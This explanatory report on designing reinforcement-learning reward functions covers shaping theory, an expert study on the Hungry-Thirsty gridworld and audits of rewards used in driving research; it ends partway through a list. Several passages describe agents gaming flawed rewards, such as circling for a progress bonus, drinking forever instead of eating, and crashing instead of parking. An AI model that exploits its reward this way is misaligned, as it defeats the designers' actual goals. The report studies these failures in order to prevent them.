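# Hand-Written and Automatically Searched Reward Functions: What Human Designers Contribute and Where Their Intuitions Fail

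## How a reward function differs from the goal it is meant to serve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting and receiving a number after each action. Researchers have used it to train board-game programs, to control robots and, more recently, to refine large language models after their initial training. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. Training changes the program's behaviour to increase their total, whether or not a larger total serves the designer's goal.

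People write most reward functions, revising them after seeing the behaviour they produce. Researchers have also automated the search through many candidate reward functions, and since 2023 they have used language models to write and revise reward code. Comparing the results requires distinguishing the reward function from the goal it is meant to serve. The two are easy to confuse because in simple problems they can be the same formula.

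### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. The learner is the algorithm that improves the policy from experience, together with the algorithm's settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

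The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes a more general case, in which the agent receives only observations of a hidden state and must track the rest internally.

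The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, can change which behaviour is best even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent has two ways to spend three steps, one bringing rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and the other bringing 3, 3 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the first return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the second is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, so the second option is slightly better. With γ = 0.99, the first option is better, with a return of 9.80 against 8.91.

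The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies, though practitioners often treat it as a technical setting. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that it formally belongs to the environment but that people usually choose it to make learning workable. The example also shows that a modest reward available at every step can outweigh a large one that comes once. Training maximises the sum of rewards, so a designer who looks at the reward for one state at a time can easily miss this.

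### The task metric and the reward design problem

A designer normally judges a trained agent by something other than its return. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function, R, gives the learner a number at each step during training, and might add up three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. The designer judges the trained robot by the task metric, F, which here is the fraction of attempts in which it completes the hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give a score of 0.8.

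In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explained this distinction through evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but an animal learns from rewards that its own nervous system generates, and evolution selected those rewards because they led to reproductive success. By analogy, Singh and his colleagues called the designer's score "fitness" and defined the best reward function as the one under which a given agent achieves the highest fitness, whether or not it resembles the fitness function.

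Later work turned this into a formula. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, use a version that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* adopts as well:

R* ∈ arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[F(A_M(R))]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. R is a candidate reward function and M is the environment. A_M is the learner in that environment, which takes in a reward function and outputs a trained policy. F grades the policy. E averages the grade over random variation between training runs, since two runs on the same reward can end differently. 𝓡 is the set of candidates, and "arg max" picks out the one with the highest average grade. R* is an optimal reward function, and the symbol ∈ allows for ties.

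Versions of the problem differ in what F measures. Ma and colleagues apply F to the trained policy, while Singh and colleagues apply it to the agent's whole history, including its early mistakes, and average over a range of environments as well as over chance. Under Singh and colleagues' version, a reward that produces good behaviour early scores higher than one that produces the same behaviour late.

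In either version, R affects the outcome only through what the learner does with it. A reward function is called valid here if its best possible policy also does as well as possible on the task metric. Validity does not depend on how good the learner is, but how well a reward function solves the design problem does. A valid reward is a bad solution if the learner makes no progress with it. An invalid one can work reasonably well if the learner picks up useful behaviour and never finds the policy that would exploit the flaw, though a stronger learner or a longer training run may then make the results worse.

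The formula also treats F as given, which is often reasonable for a laboratory task but not for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car, and notes that different stakeholders would weigh them differently. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) explains that even a careful specification tends to leave something out, because designers picture particular scenarios and an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others. The reward design problem therefore covers the gap between R and F, but not any gap between F and what people want.

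### Why designers add rewards, and when it is safe

The obvious reward function for a task is the task metric itself, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every step returns the same number. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) mentions robot arms that must reach for, grasp and place an object before any success registers. An untrained agent moving more or less at random almost never completes that sequence, so almost every attempt scores 0 and the agent has no basis for preferring one failed attempt to another. When it does succeed, it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the success.

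A dense reward gives the agent informative feedback throughout the task. Designers usually create one by shaping, which means adding bonuses for intermediate steps such as moving the gripper closer to the cube. In the textbook case, the agent trains on the original reward plus the bonuses, but the designer still judges it by the original reward alone. The policy that is best under the combined reward may not be best under the original.

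Bahrpeyma recounts the standard cautionary example, a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without arriving. If each step towards the goal earns 1 and each step away carries no penalty, a lap with four steps each way earns 4, and the agent can keep increasing its total by riding more laps.

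Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them. Papers usually write the bonus as F; the letter B will do here, since F already stands for the task metric:

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. A designer might choose one that rises as the agent nears the goal. The bonus rewards the agent for increases in potential and penalizes it for decreases. If two neighbouring squares have potentials of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the step up gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and the step back gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth between them.

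The general proof is a cancellation. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) and γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term approaches zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. In tasks that end, the first term could depend on how they end, so designers conventionally set the potential to zero in every final state.

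As Bahrpeyma explains, Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other form of bonus is safe in all possible environments, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. People sometimes overstate this result. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but someone has to show that it is. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a potential speeds up learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that for Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. This holds as long as the agent's choices depend only on how the actions in a state compare with one another. On this view, safe shaping gives the learner a first guess, which can slow learning if it is a bad one.

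Most shaping in practice does not take the form that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight they examined in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy. These omissions do not prove that the shaping did harm, but it could have. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

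Robotics research has also relied mainly on ordinary shaping, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, and the paper's tests on a humanoid robot suggest why. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, although it coped much better when the experimenters rescaled the reward terms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its language-model-generated rewards lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, and warns that bonuses given at every step can favour policies that delay finishing the task.

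### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

Singh and colleagues tested their ideas in a toy problem that Booth and colleagues later adapted to study expert designers. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid, which walls with gaps in them divide into four rooms. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The experimenters draw the corners at random for each new agent and keep them fixed while that agent learns. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, under these rules:

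- Eating works only at the food, and it fails when the agent is thirsty. A successful meal leaves the agent not hungry for one step, after which hunger returns.
- Drinking works only at the water. Once the agent has drunk, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.
- The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to it directly.

The agent must therefore go back and forth, drinking when thirsty and eating when not. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the distance between the corners matters. Booth and colleagues put it at 5 steps in the easiest layouts of the 6 × 6 grid and 16 in the hardest. An agent that walks straight from the water to the food can still eat when it arrives about 59 per cent of the time in the easiest layouts (0.9⁵) and about 19 per cent in the hardest (0.9¹⁶). Singh and colleagues ran each agent for one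 continuous life of 75,000 steps. Booth and colleagues used episodes of 200 steps and added a smaller 4 × 4 grid, where the distances are 3 and 9 steps.

Rewards in this domain ignore location and depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers in square brackets describe one completely:

| Position | Condition of the agent | Value if the reward copies the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hungry and thirsty | 0 |
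| 2 | hungry, not thirsty | 0 |
| 3 | not hungry but thirsty | 1 |
| 4 | neither | 1 |

The sparse reward is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. The third condition is rare because it occurs only when thirst returns just as the agent eats.

Suppose a designer wants to encourage drinking and writes [0, 0.5, 1, 1]. An agent that walks to the water and stays there, drinking, collects 0.5 on most steps. Over a 200-step episode it collects somewhat less than 100 before discounting, but its task metric is 0. Whether a policy that actually eats can collect more depends on the layout and the discount factor. Most of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout.

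A potential-based bonus for drinking would avoid the trap. Let Φ be 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, with γ = 0.99. The bonus is then 0.495 for quenching thirst, −0.5 for becoming thirsty again, and −0.005 for each further step without thirst, so the agent gains nothing by waiting at the water. But this bonus depends on the states before and after a step, and a reward in the four-number notation can depend on only one of them. Shaping written in that notation therefore lacks the general guarantee, but it can still be useful. When Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards of this type, the best one was shaped.

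### Writing, searching and learning

A designer who writes a reward by hand typically picks a few measurable quantities, weights them and adjusts the weights after watching the trained agent. An automated search does much of this work by generating many candidate rewards, training a policy on each and keeping those that rank highest on a chosen signal. That signal may be the task metric, which Ma and colleagues use, or the judgement of a model or a person. People still decide which candidates the search can generate and which signal ranks them.

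A system can also learn a reward function from data about what people want, an approach that Roy calls reward modelling. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations, and preference-based methods fit one to people's choices between examples of behaviour. Unlike a searched reward, which has to produce a policy that scores well, a learned reward has to agree with the human data. A reward that ranks finished behaviour just as people do can still fail to produce a high-scoring policy if it gives an untrained agent too little to learn from.

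## Why experts' hand-written rewards often ask for the wrong behaviour

In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, a designer can get a valid reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], by copying the task metric. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this task, and 16 submitted one whose best policy was wrong in the hardest layout. The study is small, but the participants talked through their decisions as they worked, so it offers evidence about why they went wrong as well as how often.

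### Designing by trial and error

Before the experiment, Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people at universities and large companies who had designed a reward function within the past year. Of these, 22 (92 per cent) had used trial and error on their most recent one. Knox and colleagues found the same in research on driving. They had descriptions of the design process for eight publications, and in all eight the researchers had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts.

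The survey answers also suggest where the numbers come from. Respondents could give more than one answer. Ten had started from a performance objective for the task, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and 15 had started from somebody else's reward. To judge the result, 18 watched the agent after training and only two scored example trajectories (records of what an agent did over an episode). Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole, but watching an agent can't reveal a flaw that matters only in a layout the agent hasn't encountered.

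### The experiment and the test for validity

The participants came from four US research universities. They were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Participants received $40 for a one-hour session. They chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, then trained an agent and revised their choices. During training they could see the task metric, the return under their own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. They had to train at least three agents, and five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination. The experimenters promised another $10 to anyone whose submission produced one of the ten best agents by cumulative performance. The first 12 participants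 worked on the 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the remaining 18 got the 4 × 4 grid.

A reward's validity depends on its best policy, which training an agent may fail to find. Booth and colleagues therefore used value iteration, which computes a policy directly from the rules of the environment. It starts by guessing the return available from each state. For each action in a state, it then adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads, and it replaces the state's guess with the highest total. It repeats this until the guesses almost stop changing, then chooses the action with the highest total in each state.

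The food and water can occupy the corners in 12 ways, and participants had to write a single reward for all of them. For a given placement, the researchers computed one policy from the sparse reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, and another from the participant's reward and chosen discount factor. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes and compared the scores on the task metric. They counted the reward as valid for that placement if the participant's policy matched the sparse-reward policy.

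| Grid | Valid in the easiest placements | Valid in the hardest placements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Five people wrote rewards that failed even when the food and water were close together. Another 11 wrote rewards that worked in that layout but failed when the two were far apart. Booth and colleagues take these results as support for *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposes that a system should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as an exact statement of it.

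### Shaping that nobody needed

Almost every participant (97 per cent) shaped the reward, although all the algorithms on offer could learn from the sparse one. At the standard discount factor, the sparse reward passes the validity test by construction. Most of the participants who failed the test had therefore replaced a valid reward, available in the task description, with an invalid one.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues observe that one of the textbook's own examples breaks this rule by adding a bonus for exploration. The participants also had a reason to break it, because cumulative performance favours an agent that learns early. When Singh and his colleagues searched rewards of this form, the best one they found was shaped. Wanting to shape the reward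 was reasonable, but most participants did not check whether the extra terms had changed the best policy.

Shi and Knox suggest a procedure that might help. The designer lists a task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then rewards measurable outcomes instead of the steps that seem to lead to them. Their paper presents the procedure and its theory, so it is not yet known whether designers who follow it write fewer invalid rewards.

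### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

To find out how participants had reached their numbers, Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the session transcripts and grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes, then ten broad ones. Participants used reasoning, intuition, hypotheses, folklore, trial and error and sometimes random choice, and often switched between them. But most of them, 83 per cent, rated how good it was to be in each condition and turned the ratings into rewards.

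Participant P25, for example, assigned the maximum reward of 1 to the best condition, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. P25 also considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger. The best policy under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. P28 took a similar approach and chose "some arbitrary small value" for one of the four conditions.

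P25's ratings are a fairly sensible description of which conditions are pleasant, but the return depends on how long the agent can remain in each condition and what it has to go through to reach a better one. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone also reported a similarly short-sighted approach in 2015 among non-experts who taught agents by giving them feedback.

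Participant P23, one of the few who saw the danger, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives a reward of 0.5 for that condition. This reward function was valid when the food and water were close together and invalid when they were as far apart as possible.

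A rough calculation (this report's own, not Booth and colleagues') shows how this can happen. It compares the average reward per step for two ways of behaving, ignoring discounting.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry but is thirsty on only about one step in ten. It earns 0.5 on each step when it is hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 when it is both, so it averages about 0.45 per step (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.05)), wherever the food is.

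An agent that commutes drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst returns and walks back. If thirst returns on the way out, it turns round at once. Each drink buys ten thirst-free steps on average. With the food d steps away, the agent spends an average of W = 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ) of those steps walking out, at 0.5 each, and the other 10 − W eating, at 1 each. It then needs another W steps to walk back hungry and thirsty, at −0.05 each. Its average reward per step is therefore

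[0.5W + (10 − W) − 0.05W] / (10 + W)

The 4 × 4 grid, on which P23 worked, has shortest and longest distances of 3 and 9 steps:

| Average per round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Steps walking out | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Steps eating | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Steps walking back | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Total reward | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Reward per step when commuting | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Reward per step when staying at the water | 0.45 | 0.45 |

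Commuting yields more reward than staying at the water at 3 steps and less at 9, with the break-even point between 7 and 8. The same four numbers therefore reward the right behaviour in one layout and the wrong behaviour in the other. The calculation omits the step spent drinking and only approximates when thirst interrupts a meal. Accounting for both lowers the commuting figures to about 0.62 and 0.39, which doesn't change the order. The problem can't arise under the sparse reward, because an agent that stays at the water gets no reward.

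The problem was the sizes of P23's numbers, not the ranking of the four conditions. Replacing both 0.5s with 0.3 would have kept the same ranking, but by the rough method commuting would then have earned about 0.34 per step at the longest distance and staying about 0.27. Someone comparing conditions one at a time cannot tell which sizes are safe.

P25's reward fails for a related reason. Its penalty of −1 for being hungry and thirsty applies on every step of the walk back to the water, so in the longest layout an agent that commutes averages slightly less than zero reward, while one that stays put averages about 0.17. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect during the session and realised that the penalty was too large.

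Booth and colleagues conclude that inattention to accumulated reward was the main cause of the invalid rewards. Their evidence is good but indirect. They don't report whether the people who mentioned accumulation wrote valid rewards more often than the others, and P23 shows that mentioning it is not enough. Rating states also doesn't guarantee an invalid reward. If 25 of the 30 participants rated states and 14 wrote rewards that were valid in the hardest placements, at least nine did both. I would read "main cause" as the weaker claim that people who rate states depend on luck to write a valid reward, and that their chances get worse as the food moves further away.

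### How far the findings generalise

Nearly all the participants were students, so more experienced designers might do better. Two later studies make that less likely, though both are small. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners, all of whom had done research on reinforcement learning, to choose between two rewards for the 4 × 4 Hungry-Thirsty grid. When participants saw only the reward functions and a ranked set of example trajectories, they picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of them did no better than chance. The researchers had chosen pairs likely to mislead someone who looks only at immediate rewards, so these figures probably overstate the difficulty of an ordinary choice.

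In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. All the participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. Their task was to match a domain expert's preferences. Five of them formed a control group, which saw the returns that each set of weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. Agents trained on this group's final rewards reached the landing pad in 20 per cent of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. For five people, this is consistent with one reward that nearly always worked and four that nearly never did. Members of the control group adjusted the weights about 50 times each but could not train an agent between adjustments, so the result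 is more about how well people can judge a reward from its numbers than about practitioners' usual trial and error.

The 53 per cent failure rate is a poor estimate of how often rewards fail outside Hungry-Thirsty, which is a toy domain. Designers there set only four numbers and can copy the task metric, whereas a robotics task may have dozens of terms and no metric that anyone can write down. But Hungry-Thirsty also makes it unusually easy to reward a necessary subgoal that the agent can repeat for ever, and a task without such a subgoal would probably produce fewer invalid rewards. The mechanism, in which the agent keeps collecting a repeatable reward instead of completing the task, is more likely to carry over. The bicycle that circled for its progress bonus is an example from a different task.

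Participants also had only an hour. The food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried about four different rewards on average, so some may never have seen the hardest layout. With a week, they might have found the flaw. But extra time doesn't reliably help people who only inspect the numbers. In the 2025 study, six of the 11 practitioners spent longer choosing without the researchers' alignment score than with it, and still chose worse.

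The validity test is strict because it fails a reward for any shortfall on the task metric. It also uses the participant's own discount factor, so a sound reward could fail because the discount factor was badly chosen. Participants' bonuses depended on how well the trained agent performed, not on whether the reward was valid. An invalid reward may still have produced a decent agent within the session, and the same study found that many participants had tuned their rewards to a particular learner.

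Outside the laboratory, readers often can't run such a test. Validity depends on the reward, the discount factor and when an episode ends. Knox and colleagues checked ten driving papers for these details and found only one that described them thoroughly. They had to get the missing details from the authors.

### Non-experts writing goals and rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with members of the public, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. The experiment compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends. The researchers expected people to find goals easier to write correctly.

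In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward meant to produce the behaviour. For the reward, they filled in a grid with the points earned for taking a given action while a given fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts, and used value iteration to check whether each reward led to the behaviour in the video.

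| Version of the experiment | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos marked which facts had stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The large advantage for rewards in the main experiment came mostly from one misunderstanding. When writing goals, people included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. When the videos made such changes visible, the advantage disappeared. Overall, people seem to have written goals and rewards about equally well, although rewards took longer (an average of 149 seconds, against 82 for goals, in the main experiment) and most people preferred goals.

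Another 15 people read a goal or a reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time when given a goal and 91 per cent when given a reward, far better than the practitioners who chose between rewards in Hungry-Thirsty.

These findings don't conflict with the expert study. Rani and colleagues compared rewards with goals, and the two could tie even if people made many mistakes with both. In the main experiment, more than half of the rewards were wrong. The tasks also lacked the feature that led the experts into mistakes. Nothing happened by chance, the agent could not get stuck in a loop, and each reward had to reproduce one behaviour in one setting, whereas P23 needed numbers that worked at every distance. The scoring was also more lenient. A reward counted as correct even if other behaviours tied with the demonstrated one for best, and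 four of the 45 rewards in the main experiment passed this way.

If the main difficulty is adding up rewards over long, uncertain periods, people should do better in short, predictable tasks, and the prediction results fit that. But the two studies also differ in their participants, interface and scoring, among other things, so comparing them can't establish that explanation. A better test would give the same people tasks with and without repeatable rewards.

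### Tasks that no reward can express

In Hungry-Thirsty, a valid reward exists and the designer can write it down in a few seconds. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some other tasks have no valid Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. The proof concerns what a reward can express, not how easily an agent learns from it.

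"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it shows that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. One example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state records the agent's position but not its previous move, so the reward cannot distinguish a step that continues in the same direction from one that changes it.

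In a smaller example, an agent moves between two states and can take action A or B in each. The designer will accept A in the first state and B in the second, or the reverse, but not the same action in both. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then A and B must be equally good in each state, since one optimal policy uses A there and the other uses B. Choosing A in both states is therefore optimal too, as is choosing B in both, so any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two forbidden ones optimal.

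Another counterexample is less troubling. The designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that no reward can separate the two because they lead to identical behaviour. A designer would lose little by giving up that preference. But inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, some were inexpressible under nearly every condition they tried, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

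The limit applies to any reward of this kind, whether it comes from a person, an automated search or a language model. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for cases where the environment is finite and fully known and the designer can state the task in one of the three forms. The algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It can also look for one reward that works across several known environments. Such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write a reward that is right everywhere.

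Changing the form of the reward can remove some of these limits. If the state on the grid also recorded the agent's last move, a reward could penalise every change of direction. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. But a standard learner maximises a single number, so a designer who uses several must also decide how the learner should treat them.

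## Testing a written reward against judgements of whole outcomes

Participant P23, whose Hungry-Thirsty reward worked at short distances and failed at long ones, could have found the flaw without training an agent. At the longest distance, an episode spent drinking at the water earns more reward than one spent going back and forth to eat, although anyone who understands the task prefers the second.

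Several researchers have built tests on comparisons like this. The designer describes a few complete trajectories, asks people which they prefer, adds up the reward each would earn and checks whether the two rankings agree. The tests assume that people judge finished outcomes more reliably than they set numbers for single steps. In support of this, Knox and colleagues claim only that people struggle to score trajectories consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. Calculating the rewards requires only addition, so the result doesn't depend on any particular learner.

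### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues applied this test to the reward functions in the ten driving papers they had examined in detail. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place, and they expected everybody to prefer the second outcome. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

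One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. This reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car ends up fully in the wrong lane and 0.00002, the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, if a collision destroys the car. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed and loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane, for a total of about 501, while a parked car earns 0.

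The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. But other reasonable assumptions would not close most of the gaps. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research projects, so the result is evidence about how researchers write rewards, not about the cars companies put on the road.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

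A reward can rank success, parking and crashing correctly and still favour dangerous driving, because a real policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes crashes. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which success returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten and otherwise succeeds has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over parking. As with P23's reward, the outcomes are in the right order but the relative sizes of their returns are wrong.

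To find out how much risk a reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues calculate the success rate p at which driving and parking have equal expected returns:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

They applied this to the two rewards that had ranked parking above crashing. One, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, deducts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 when the car gets across.

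| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Stays still until the 20-second limit | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

This gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. At that rate, the car completes 0.835 / 0.165, or about 5.06, crossings for every crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward still favours driving with a collision about every 110 metres.

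The other reward, for driving through crowds, allows one collision every 1.02 km. That is about 2,000 times the collision rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They used these drivers as a very rough lower bound on the level of safety society accepts, since American law lets sober teenagers drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of these drunk teenagers.

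The obvious fix is to raise the collision penalty. By the same arithmetic, the penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require even the drunk teenager's level of safety. An agent that still drives badly might then learn to stay parked, because the risk of a collision outweighs the reward for arriving, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Some learning software can also undo the fix by clipping rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision subtracts only as much reward as an arrival adds, however large the designer makes the penalty.

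### The eight checks

These two comparisons belong to a list of eight checks. In the 2023 journal version, Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first five as a flaw in the reward, and failure on the last three as a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no argument that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did. Of the 8 examined closely, none showed that it was safe |
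| 2. Wrong preferences | A worse trajectory with a higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A preference for driving at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, but one racing agent kept to the middle of the track at the cost of speed |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward, such as passenger comfort | No count |
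| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes to the reward made to improve an agent's performance | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues point out that trial and error may explain the absence of catastrophic loopholes, because designers would have noticed and removed them. They also accept designers using trial and error to tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true one, or changing the true reward when an agent's behaviour teaches them something about what they want.

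If a paper describes its reward function but omits the time limit, readers cannot tell how much risk the reward encourages. For intersections with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. If everything else stays the same, waiting out the limit then returns −3, p falls to 0.65, and the tolerated distance between collisions falls from 110 metres to under 50.

### Advice on writing rewards for outcomes

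Bradley Knox and James MacGlashan brought together methods for detecting these faults, and described their common causes, in a 2024 workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*. In the lecture, which covers the same subject, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the person it serves would rank them. This is a stricter standard than validity, which concerns only the best policy. The lecture warns that the field has no established best practices yet, and sketches a possible procedure:

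1. Choose the simplest set of outcome variables that distinguishes better results from worse ones, such as the time taken to reach a goal.
2. Combine them in a reward function with adjustable weights, preferably a simple weighted sum.
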